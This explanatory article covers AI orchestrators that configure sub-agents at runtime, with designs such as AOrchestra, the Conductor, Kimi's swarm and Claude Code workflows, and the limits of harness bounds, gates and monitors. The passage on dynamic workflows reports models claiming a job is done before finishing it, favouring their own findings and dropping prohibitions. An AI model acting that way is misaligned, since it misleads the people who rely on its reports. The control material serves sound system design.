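# AI systems that configure other AI systems at runtime, and why their behaviour is hard to fix in advance

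## What it means for one model to configure another

In a growing number of AI systems, one language model starts others during a task, instructs them and combines what they return. Engineers call the first model an orchestrator and the others sub-agents. When a person asks for a result, such as a repaired piece of software, the orchestrator splits the job, writes a brief for each sub-agent, picks the tools it may use and stops it when its part is done. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes the company's coding tool running tens to hundreds of sub-agents in parallel within one session. No person wrote those briefs beforehand, so it is unclear how much of the system's behaviour anyone can settle in advance.

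### From a single call to a team of agents

In a language model call, software sends the model a text, the prompt, and the model returns more text. The prompt and whatever else the model can read at that moment (earlier messages, file contents, the results of past actions) make up its context. The output grows one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats. A model is therefore a probability distribution over possible answers, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS*, and a single answer is one draw from it.

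Sampling means drawing a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Suppose a model has just written "the fault is probably in the" and gives "refund" a probability of 0.6, "tax" 0.3 and "login" 0.1. The software can adjust these probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each one to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. In theory, the same prompt then always produces the same output, but a hosted model's output can still vary because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how the server groups its requests.

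An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it use tools and act on the results. On each pass the model writes a request, for instance to run a set of tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. It also enforces limits, such as a maximum number of passes. Since a model by itself only produces text, everything it does to files, databases or websites goes through the harness, where conventional code can refuse a request. The loop can also amplify small chance differences. If the model above happens to draw "tax", it opens the tax files first, and their contents influence every later call.

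An orchestrator is an agent with a tool for starting other agents. Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns a result. The trace of a run is the time-ordered record of the agents started, the messages, and the tool calls and their results. Run-to-run variance is the difference between runs that start from the same task, tools and settings.

### Who writes the configuration

For example, the owner of an online shop might ask an orchestrator to fix payment code that returns the wrong amount of tax on partial refunds. The orchestrator may start five sub-agents. For each one, it chooses one of three models (small and cheap, medium, or large) and any subset of six tools: reading files, editing files, running the tests, searching the web, installing software packages and querying the order database.

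When an orchestrator starts a sub-agent, it chooses the sub-agent's instruction, context, tools and model, the four parts into which *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent. The instruction states the current objective and what counts as success. The context is the material selected for the agent to work from. The tools define the actions it can take, and the model is the language model that does the work. One sub-agent in the shop might get the instruction "list every place where the code computes tax on a refund, and change nothing", two source files and the owner's complaint as context, the file-reading tool, and the small model. Practical systems add further settings, such as a temperature or a limit on the number of steps. The runtime configuration is all of these settings for every agent in the run, including those the orchestrator chooses after the run has begun.

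Two of the four parts, the tools and the model, come from short lists. Six tools give 64 possible subsets, and a choice of three models brings that to 192 combinations for one sub-agent, or about 261 billion for five. The number is finite, and a rule such as "no sub-agent may have both the order database and web search" excludes many combinations without anyone listing them. The other two parts, the instruction and the context, are free text, and nobody can write out all the possibilities.

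Systems differ in how much of this they leave to the orchestrator. The table compares three designs.

| Part | Workflow written by people | Orchestrator choosing among fixed roles | Orchestrator composing each sub-agent afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | People write a prompt template for each step | People write the role's standing instructions; the orchestrator writes the particular task | The orchestrator writes it |
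| Context | Code determines which earlier results go to which step | People attach standing material to the role; the orchestrator adds what it selects for the task | The orchestrator selects it |
| Tools | People assign them to each step | People assign them to each role | The orchestrator picks from a pool that people supply |
| Model | People choose it | People choose it for each role, though the orchestrator can sometimes override them | The orchestrator picks from a list that people supply |

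The left-hand column is the oldest arrangement. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word "workflow" only for this arrangement, in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer has laid down, whereas an agent directs its own process. For the shop, a programmer might write a script with one call to find the faulty code, a second to write a fix and a third to write a test for it. The order of the calls is fixed, although the text each one produces will vary. Models can now write such scripts too, so that definition is too narrow, and a workflow is best understood as the order of steps and hand-offs in a task, whether a person or a model wrote it.

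Fixed roles still leave some choices to the main model at runtime. According to Anthropic's documentation, a role in Claude Code is a text file containing a description, standing instructions and, optionally, a list of tools and a model. The main model uses the descriptions to decide when to delegate work and to which role. A user can insist on a particular role, but the main model still writes the task. It can also choose a different model when it starts the sub-agent, which overrides the choice in the file unless a setting forces all agents to use the same model. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding tool Codex, describes similar role files, along with limits that apply regardless of what the main model decides. By default, Codex keeps at most six agent threads open at once, and sub-agents cannot start other sub-agents. OpenAI advises against raising the nesting limit unnecessarily,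 citing cost and predictability.

In the right-hand column, the orchestrator fills in all four parts. People still supply the orchestrator's own configuration and the pool it draws from. The payment-code system works this way. Its owner chose the three models, the six tools and the limit of five, and the orchestrator decides the rest.

The designs also differ in when the configuration is complete. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes early frameworks in which people defined the roles ahead of time, later systems in which a model generated the whole arrangement for each task before work began, and newer ones that write each sub-agent's configuration only after the previous sub-agent has finished. The paper's own design also lets a sub-agent pause in the middle of its work to ask the orchestrator for a different goal, more context, other tools or a larger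 step budget. In the shop, a sub-agent with only the file-reading tool might discover that the tax rates are in the order database and ask for access. Nobody could have reviewed that grant before the run, because the reason for it arose during the run.

### Three things "deterministic" can mean

People who want a system like this to be deterministic usually want deterministic control, meaning the ability to decide in advance what it will do, so that the same input and settings give the same behaviour. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of our models of systems, in the engineer's sense of simplified descriptions, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines input and behaviour. The payment-code system will almost never qualify as deterministic if behaviour means every word that five sub-agents exchange, but it may qualify every time if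 behaviour means "edits only files in the payment folder". People tend to use "deterministic" for three different demands.

The strictest form of reproducibility is exact repetition, where the same task, tools and settings produce the same trace. Checking this requires comparing at least two runs. A weaker version, which Joshi and colleagues call distributional reproducibility, requires only that outcomes keep the same frequencies over many runs. Exact repetition is useful when an engineer needs to reproduce a fault, and aviation regulators demand deterministic execution of flight-critical software, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. However, it does not show that a system works well, because a system could miscalculate a refund in the same way every time.

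A second requirement is that people know the configuration before the run. They can then apply a static check, which examines a workflow before it runs, to find out, for instance, whether any step combines two tools that should be kept separate. The three-call script for the shop meets this requirement even though its output varies from run to run. A system can also repeat exactly without meeting it. If the composing orchestrator used greedy decoding on a server free of rounding differences, and the shop never changed, its runs would be identical, but nobody would know which sub-agents it starts until it had run once.

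When a model writes a workflow script, a person can learn some of what the system will do by reading the script before it runs. Anthropic has Claude write a script that starts the sub-agents, and a person can read it before approving it. Calls to the clock and the random-number generator fail inside the script, so that a relaunched run makes the same requests for agents. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), a script may also choose the model for each sub-agent, and it may contain a loop that keeps starting agents until they find nothing new. Someone who reads that loop beforehand knows the rule for starting agents but not how many there will be.

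The last demand is that behaviour stays within stated bounds. For the shop, the owner might lay down these:

- Edits stay inside the payment folder.
- The orchestrator starts no more than five sub-agents.
- No sub-agent has both the order database and web search, so that none can read customer records and also send them out.
- No change reaches the live shop until the tests pass and a developer approves.

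One trace is enough to show a breach of any of these bounds. Bounds can also be probabilistic, such as the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. They measure consistency across repeated runs separately from safety, which they define as keeping to constraints and limiting the harm when something fails. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a rare disaster can have little effect on an average.

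Two runs of the payment-code system show how it can meet the third demand but not the other two. In the first, the orchestrator picked the refund function as the likely source of the problem. It started three sub-agents, one to read the code, one to edit it and one to run the tests, and they produced a patch that changed four lines. In the second, given the same request and settings, the orchestrator picked the tax rules instead. It started five sub-agents, tried to give one of them both web search and the order database, and ended with a patch that moved the tax calculation into a new file. The second run did not repeat the first, and nobody could have listed the sub-agents in advance. Even so, both runs stayed within the owner's bounds. The harness blocked the forbidden pair of tools, would have blocked a sixth sub-agent or an edit outside the folder, and kept each patch off the live site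 until it had passed the tests and a developer had approved it.

A runtime monitor is a program that watches events during a run and can block or stop an action. A gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) defines the gate precisely. Let *y* be the result of a run, such as a code patch, and let π(*y*) be the list of properties that later steps depend on, such as tested behaviour, new dependencies and modified file paths. Let *C* be a set of conditions written before the run. The gate accepts *y* exactly when π(*y*) satisfies *C*. Two patches with the same π count as equivalent even if their code differs, and patches with different π can both be accepted if each satisfies *C*.

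Mandl and colleagues also fix the prompt, model version, settings and tool permissions before execution, so their scheme retains much of the second demand. The acceptance rule refers to none of these. It would work just as well on a patch from sub-agents that an orchestrator had set up a minute earlier, provided nothing irreversible happened along the way. A check at the end cannot retrieve customer records that a sub-agent has already sent to a website. Mandl and colleagues accept that effects that nobody can reverse or compensate for may need to be controlled before they happen. For the shop, this means monitoring tool calls or restricting which agents get which tools.

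Bounds rule things out but do not ensure that the job gets done. An orchestrator that starts no sub-agents and changes no files meets all four of the owner's conditions. If no test covers a refund on a discounted item, a patch that gets that case wrong can pass, and the developer may not notice the error either.

Exact repetition was already in doubt for a single sampled model call, before any model configured another. An orchestrator most directly removes advance knowledge of the configuration, because it composes the sub-agents during the run. Bounds on behaviour can survive if someone can state them and ordinary software can enforce them without the model's cooperation. Which of these three properties does a system lose when a model writes the configuration, and how much of the loss can proofs, monitoring and records make up for?

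## How orchestrators create and direct other models

How much anyone can know about a run in advance depends on which choices the orchestrator makes and when. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, breaks an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start an agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. The model samples each decision like any other output, unless a person or a piece of code has already made that decision.

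### The five decisions

In the payment-code system, the orchestrator could read the refund function itself or start a sub-agent to do it. The tools in the harness shape this first decision. Schmid's *How Agents Manage Other Agents* describes a simple design in which one tool call starts a sub-agent and returns its result. The orchestrator cannot send further instructions, ask about progress or cancel, so a misunderstanding stays hidden until the result arrives. Another design has one tool that starts an agent and immediately returns an identifier, and a second that waits for agents to finish. In between, the model can start more agents or do its own work, which gives two runs more places to diverge.

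When an orchestrator delegates a task, it often has to choose which model will do it. The programmer Willison (2026) published a rule that his coding model had saved for later sessions. The rule was to give substantial coding to a mid-sized model and trivial edits to a small one, while keeping design and judgement in the main model. Willison found that his allowance for the expensive main model then ran down more slowly. Because the rule is text in the model's context, it makes the model more likely to delegate this way but doesn't guarantee it.

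Communication includes both what a sub-agent receives and what comes back. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes an orchestrator that suggested checking on its running agents. The tool it used copied one agent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context. Everything the orchestrator decided afterwards also depended on that text.

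Combining results takes judgement when they conflict. If one sub-agent traces an error to the refund function and another traces it to the tax table, the orchestrator has to choose between these findings or get a third opinion. The orchestrator also has to decide when to stop. Zhang collected 84 works up to May 2026 and found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained this decision. Builders mostly handle it with instructions and hard limits in the harness.

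Systems from 2023 and 2024 left fewer of these decisions to a model. In MetaGPT, agents played roles in a software company, such as product manager and architect, and passed work along according to a protocol written by people. AutoGen let programmers build applications out of conversations between agents. AutoAgents went further and generated a different team for each task, but Ruan and colleagues point out that the team then followed a fixed workflow.

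### AOrchestra

Ruan and colleagues built AOrchestra so that the orchestrator has only two actions. Delegate starts a sub-agent with a chosen instruction, context, set of tools and model. Finish ends the run and submits an answer. The orchestrator cannot search the web, run a command or edit a file, so it affects the outside world only through sub-agents that it has configured. A run goes as follows:

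1. The harness gives the orchestrator the task, a history of earlier subtasks, a list of tools, the price of each available model and the number of attempts left.
2. The orchestrator writes a structured reply that contains its reasoning and either a Delegate or a Finish action.
3. If it delegates, the harness starts the sub-agent, which works for up to 50 steps and reports what it completed and what went wrong.
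4. Another model reads the sub-agent's trace and summarises the progress and the remaining work.
5. The summary joins the history and the loop starts again, for at most ten attempts.

One of the published traces comes from GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The task was to find how many of a museum's twelve Chinese zodiac figures have a visible hand. In its first instruction, the orchestrator suggested catalogue numbers from memory, but these belonged to unrelated drawings, and its second instruction ruled them out. Before running out of time, the fifth sub-agent found that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator added this to the sixth sub-agent's context. By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator's tentative answer was eleven. It used further attempts to check the other figures, then submitted eleven,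 which was correct. The run cost about $3. Nobody could have written the sixth sub-agent's context in advance, because it included what the fifth had found during the run.

Sub-agents seem to do better when the orchestrator selects their context. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 GAIA questions, changing only the context and keeping the sub-agents' model, tools and standing prompt the same. Sub-agents got 86% right with no context beyond the instruction, 84% with the orchestrator's entire history, and 96% with context the orchestrator had selected. The gap is only five or six questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, it suggests that people have reason to leave the free-text part of the configuration to the model, even though that part is the hardest to check beforehand.

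Ruan and colleagues also tested AOrchestra on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults with tests that check the repair. They compared it with ReAct (a plain single agent), the coding agents OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, and, on these two benchmarks, Claude Code. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in one run. The second figure in each cell is the best result from a comparison system using that row's model.

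| Sub-agent model | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.0 against 66.1 | 52.9 against 34.3 | 82.0 against 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.9 against 63.6 | 31.4 against 30.0 | 76.0 against 84.0 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 60.6 against 54.6 | 35.7 against 34.3 | 70.0 against 68.0 |

The gains are large in the first row and much smaller below it. To save money, Ruan and colleagues ran only 70 of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 100 of the SWE-Bench tasks, so the two narrow leads on Terminal-Bench are one task each. With DeepSeek, AOrchestra did worse on SWE-Bench than mini-SWE-agent. Gemini-3-Flash was the orchestrator throughout, so the lower rows also mix the effect of AOrchestra's design with the effect of adding Gemini, which the comparison systems there did not use.

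An orchestrator can learn this job by imitation. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than Gemini-3-Flash, on about 2,000 recorded runs that Gemini had orchestrated. For each recorded situation *s*, training adjusted the small model's parameters θ to raise log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*a*\* | *s*), where *a*\* is the action Gemini took and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability the small model gives it. With Gemini as the sub-agent model, the small orchestrator's GAIA score rose from 57.0% to 68.5%. The trained model learned from the examples, without a stated rule, to make 56% more attempts before stopping, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

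The orchestrator can also improve without changing its parameters. In this variant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads summaries of six runs, along with their success rate and cost, and rewrites the part of the orchestrator's instruction that covers delegation and choice of model. This repeats for five rounds, with the better of the old and new versions carried into the next round. When the orchestrator could choose among several models, the rewriting raised its GAIA score from 72.1% to 75.2%, or five more questions out of 165, and cut the average cost from $0.70 to $0.57. Using Gemini-3-Flash for everything still scored higher, at 80.0%, for $0.79. A person who approved the original instruction would now be running a different one, though the new text stays fixed after the last round and anyone can read it.

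### The Conductor

The Conductor, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes its whole plan before any other model starts work. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues trained it from a model with 7 billion parameters (*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, 2025). It directs much larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as several open ones.

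A plan has three lists of equal length. The first contains subtasks in ordinary English, the second assigns a worker model to each, and the third specifies which earlier answers each worker receives. For one programming problem, the Conductor assigned worker 2 to devise an algorithm and worker 0 to implement it with access to worker 2's answer. The harness runs the steps in order, up to five, and returns the last worker's output. Of the four parts of a configuration, the Conductor sets the instruction, context and model, but its plans don't list tools.

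Nielsen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the better-rewarded ones more probable. A plan earned 0 if software could not read the three lists, 0.5 if the lists were readable but the final answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was right. The method samples a group of plans for the same problem, runs them all and scores each plan *i* against the rest of its group:

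*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four plans earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the normalised scores are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the first plan more probable and the last one less probable. The reward depends only on whether the lists are readable and whether the answer is right. A correct plan earns the same reward whether it uses one worker or five, so training the Conductor does not favour plans that a person would find easy to predict.

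The Conductor trained for 200 rounds on 960 problems. Early on, it wrote sensible subtasks but made little use of collaboration. By the end, it was assigning planners and having workers check and refine one another's answers. It averaged 77.3% across seven tests of mathematics, programming, and general and scientific knowledge, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, its best worker overall. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single worker on that test.

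Because the plan is complete before the first worker starts, a program could read the second and third lists and reject, for example, any plan that shows one company's model the output of another's. The subtasks are harder to check because they are free text. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that can name itself as a worker, look at its first plan and the latest answer, and then either return that answer or write a new plan. A limit on how many times it can call itself prevents an endless loop, but a program cannot check the second plan before work starts, because that plan does not exist until the first has run.

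### Kimi's trained swarm

AOrchestra makes at most ten delegations per task, and the Conductor's plans have at most five steps. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning to train an orchestrator for much larger teams of sub-agents. The method updates the orchestrator's parameters and leaves the sub-agents' unchanged.

Rewarding only the final result creates a problem here. An untrained orchestrator divides work badly, so runs with sub-agents may do worse than runs in which it works alone. Training then pushes it towards working alone. If it stops starting sub-agents altogether, no run in the group contains an example of good delegation, and comparing the runs can no longer correct the habit. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. Its technical report on Kimi K2.5 gives a reward with three terms:

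*r* = *r*<sub>perf</sub> + λ<sub>1</sub> *r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> *r*<sub>finish</sub>

The first term rewards success at the whole task. The second rewards starting sub-agents, which counters the collapse, but on its own it could lead an orchestrator to start many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The third term therefore rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero during training, so by the end only success at the whole task is rewarded.

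Zhang cites Moonshot's own figures, which say Kimi K2.5 could run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and its successor, K2.6, up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Zhang treats these figures as a description of what Moonshot deployed, since no outside group has reproduced the training. The number of sub-agents a model uses on a given task is a learned tendency, and a reward can make a choice more or less likely but cannot rule it out. If the owner of the shop wants no more than five sub-agents, the limit has to be set in the harness.

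*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (Epoch AI, August 2025) predicted that developers would move beyond elaborate prompts and train models for teamwork. Kimi is the clearest public case of such training that Zhang found. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding tools run parallel agents, but not whether either company trains its models to coordinate. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article about Claude Opus 5, Anthropic disclosed little about how it built the model but said the model is better at delegating to sub-agents without being told to. Upgrading the model in an existing system may therefore change how the system delegates, even if the instructions stay the same.

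### Scripts that start agents in Claude Code

In late May 2026, Anthropic released dynamic workflows, a Claude Code feature in which the model writes a script that starts sub-agents. With ordinary sub-agents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into its context. In a workflow, the script contains the loops and branches and stores the intermediate results, and only the final answer returns to Claude's context. The script is ordinary JavaScript with a few added functions. One starts a single sub-agent, another runs a sub-agent for each item in a list, and a third starts several at once and waits for all of them.

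Anthropic's engineers give three reasons for moving the plan out of a single long conversation. Claude sometimes declares a job done before finishing it, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to judge them. It can also lose track of the original request over many turns, especially after a summary drops a detail such as a prohibition. A script can loop over all 50 items and give each finding to a separate agent for checking.

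For the launch, Anthropic described how the developer Jarred Sumner used workflows to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in another programming language. One workflow worked out how the new code should manage memory. In the next, hundreds of agents translated files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. A loop then repaired errors until the build and the tests ran clean. Eleven days after the first change, the new version had about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. Bun's developers had not yet put it into production.

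The script settles some parts of the configuration and leaves others open until the run.

| Choice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Order of the stages, branches and loops | The script |
| Each sub-agent's instruction | The script, which may insert earlier results into the text |
| Number of sub-agents | The script if it has a fixed list of items; otherwise also the results of earlier agents |
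| Model | The script can name one, but an organisation's list of permitted models can force a substitute |
| Format of an answer | The script, if it specifies one |
| Content of an answer, and which tool calls lead to it | The sub-agent, during the run |

Suppose the payment-code owner asks for a workflow that lists every place where the code computes tax and then starts one agent per place. The order of these two stages is fixed, but if the first agent lists nine places in one run and eleven in another, the second stage will have nine agents in one run and eleven in the other. A fixed answer format limits such differences only slightly. The harness checks that an answer has the required fields, and the call returns an error after five failed attempts. But an answer with the right fields can still list the wrong places.

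Claude also samples the script itself, so asking for the same thing twice may produce two different workflows. A user can remove this source of variation by saving a script as a command and running it again with new inputs. Anthropic's documentation describes this as running the same orchestration each time. The loops and branches in the script are the same on every run, but what the sub-agents do inside them can vary.

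A relaunched run can reuse saved results from sub-agents that had finished, which makes it look more repeatable than it is. If four agents started in the order A, B, C, D and B failed, the relaunch reuses A's result and runs the other three again, even though C and D may have finished the first time. The harness restarts a stalled agent from the same prompt without its earlier transcript, but files the agent had already changed stay changed, so the new attempt starts in a different environment.

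Some controls on the size of a run are only advice to the model. A user can set a guideline for how many agents Claude should aim for, but a request that calls for a different scale overrides it. Claude Code displays a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on course to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning does not pause the run. The software also caps how many agents one run can start, and a user can set a token budget.

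Claude Code Projects, a later product released in September 2026, again uses a model as a live coordinator. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes how one long conversation splits a goal into threads, gives each to a full Claude Code session with its own copy of the code, and reviews the results. The threads share a memory of deadlines and decisions. Churchill had run a similar arrangement by hand for months and found it easy to start parallel work but hard to keep the shared memory up to date. When a fact in the memory goes stale, every thread that relies on it makes the same mistake. Because shared memory links the threads' errors in this way, a second thread's agreement is weak evidence that the first one is right.

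### Performance and cost

Anthropic made its early case for orchestration with a research tool in which a lead agent sends sub-agents to search in parallel. On the company's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. Anthropic also found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using more tokens, which separate contexts make possible. A single agent allowed to use more tokens might achieve some of the same gain with fewer configurations, which matters to an owner who wants predictable behaviour.

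Multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, according to Cara Phillips in Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), because agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. AOrchestra cost about eleven times as much per GAIA question as a single ReAct agent using the same model, Gemini-3-Flash ($0.79 against $0.07), but answered 80% correctly instead of 49%. In *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, Yan cites another Anthropic engineer, Prithvi Rajasekaran, who found that a single prompt produced a decent prototype of an application in 20 minutes for $9, while a harness with three agents took six hours and $200 to produce one that worked.

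Parallel work can save time. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, three concurrent tasks took about twelve minutes instead of roughly 25. But Phillips warns that systems with several agents often take longer overall than a single agent, because total computation grows so much. Phillips recommends using several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material is crowding an agent's context, when subtasks can run independently, and when an agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. Otherwise the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefits. In one experiment, agents divided into planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Phillips also calls each added agent "another source of unexpected behavior".

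The advantage of using sub-agents also changes as models improve. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that sub-agents added only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. This figure and the 90.2% come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the small gain fits the article's argument that a harness is built on assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date.

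By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to remove sub-agents. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), Diane Sarkis describes companies that gave each department its own sub-agent until the system resembled the organisation chart. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent frequently produced better results than the team of sub-agents, often faster and at lower cost. The single agent loads written instructions, called skills, only when it needs them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, and notes that Anthropic does not name its customers. Cornelißen also points out that each team tested its own sub-agent but nobody measured the overall result, a fault that no single department would notice.

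This advice conflicts with dynamic workflows less than it appears to, because Sarkis is mainly concerned with routers, planners and departmental specialists that people designed in advance. Sarkis still recommends sub-agents for parallel tasks whose context can be discarded afterwards, and for cases where a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up. Sub-agents would therefore suit a large code migration but not a customer's question about an invoice. Using a single agent does not fix the configuration in advance, because the agent chooses which skills and tools to load during each run. This approach does remove the briefs and summaries that models write for one another, along with the risk of losing details at each hand-off.

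Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the models or from people testing their own designs. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched products for managing teams of agents on the same day in February 2026. Ars Technica noted in *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots and start managing* (2026) that no independent evaluation had confirmed their advantage. Controlled comparisons of team structures are a better guide because they can vary the team while keeping the task and budget the same.

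### How much the chosen configuration varies

Builders usually report how often a system succeeds, but seldom how much its configuration varies between runs. For AOrchestra, Ruan and colleagues give both the success rate for one run and the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs. With Claude-4.5-haiku sub-agents on SWE-Bench, these figures are 70% and 84%, so at least 14 of the 100 tasks must have succeeded in one run and failed in another. The scores do not show whether the orchestrator wrote different instructions in those runs, picked different tools, or set up the same sub-agents and got worse answers from them by chance.

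Nielsen and colleagues repeated each evaluation of the Conductor up to 16 times and calculated standard errors, which is more than most builders do. A standard error on accuracy measures how uncertain the score is, and it can be tiny even if the Conductor writes a new plan every time, provided the plans succeed equally often. Kimi's figure of 300 sub-agents is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much the number would vary if the same request were sent twenty times. The account of the Bun rewrite covers a single run of one project.

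The measurement would not be hard. Claude Code saves the script of every run to a file, so a user can compare it line by line with an earlier one. AOrchestra's Delegate actions record each part of the configuration in a separate field. Someone could give the payment-code system the same request twenty times and record how many sub-agents it starts, which models it picks and how often it tries to give one sub-agent both web search and the order database. An 80% success rate would not show how often it tries that combination.

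## Systems that change their own settings

An agent can also change its own configuration. Some changes last for a single token, some for a whole task, and some persist through every later session. The longer a change lasts, the more of the agent's later behaviour depends on a setting that no person chose.

### Temperature for each token

A person or a provider normally sets one temperature for a whole answer, although the best value depends on the task. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched for the best fixed setting for a model with 8 billion parameters and found a temperature of 0.8 for one mathematics test and 0.3 for a set of difficult science questions. Their system, AutoDeco, has the model choose a temperature for every token.

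AutoDeco also chooses top-p, a setting that limits which tokens can be drawn. The software sorts the tokens from most to least probable and keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least *P*.

Before each token, a model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state *h*<sub>t</sub>, and from it a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. AutoDeco adds two small neural networks, called heads, that read the same hidden state:

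*T*<sub>t</sub> = temperature head(*h*<sub>t</sub>)

*P*<sub>t</sub> = top-p head(*h*<sub>t</sub>, *T*<sub>t</sub>)

*p* = softmax(*l*<sub>t</sub> / *T*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *l*<sub>t</sub> is the list of raw scores, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to one. Dividing the scores by *T* is equivalent to the temperature adjustment described earlier.

In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.5 gave "refund" a probability of about 0.78, "tax" 0.20 and "login" 0.02. If the heads predict that temperature and *P* = 0.9, the first two probabilities add up to 0.98, which is above *P*, so the software drops "login" and rescales the others to about 0.80 and 0.20. For the next token, the heads might predict a higher temperature and the software might drop nothing.

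Training the top-p head takes a trick, because a hard cut gives the training method no indication of which way to adjust *P*. During training, Wang and colleagues multiply each token's probability by a soft mask instead:

*m* = exp(−α · max(0, *c* − *P*))

where *c* is the running total of probability up to and including that token. With α = 30, a token whose running total is 0.1 above the threshold keeps about 5% of its probability. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the heads, for 400 steps, on solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four mathematics tests. Default sampling means a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut.

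| Model | Greedy decoding | Default sampling | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 46.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 | 34.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5 | 56.6 | 58.1 |

AutoDeco also had the highest average for all four models on tests outside mathematics. The paper reports a gain of 4.4 points on these tests for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the individual test scores imply a gain of about 1.6. A single fixed setting scored within a point of AutoDeco when Wang and colleagues tuned it on the test questions, which nobody can do in practice. The heads add about 1.7% to the time an answer takes.

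A developer can no longer find such a model's temperature in its configuration, because the value exists only during the run. The heads contain no random step, so the same context gives the same *T* and *P*, apart from rounding differences. The software introduces randomness when it samples the token.

Asking the model for less randomness only partly works. After extra training on such commands, a request for low diversity cut the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the effect held on 99 of 100 test questions. But a request for no randomness produced only a modest drop, far short of greedy decoding. An engineer who needs greedy decoding would have to override the heads in software.

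### Reasoning effort for each task

Reasoning models also control how much they reason before they answer. They write intermediate text until they generate a token that marks the end of their reasoning. Users can often set an effort level, such as low, medium or high, which influences the length of the reasoning but does not fix it. Some products also let the model control whether it reasons at all. In the payment-code system, the orchestrator might use 300 tokens on one refund complaint and 20,000 on the next. The harness can cap the number of tokens to limit the cost, but a cap may cut the model off before it reaches an answer.

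Chance differences can affect the result more when a model reasons at length. Wang and colleagues suggest this may explain AutoDeco's small gain on the Qwen3 model in the table. That model answers without reasoning first, so its answers are shorter and their accuracy probably depends less on the sampling settings.

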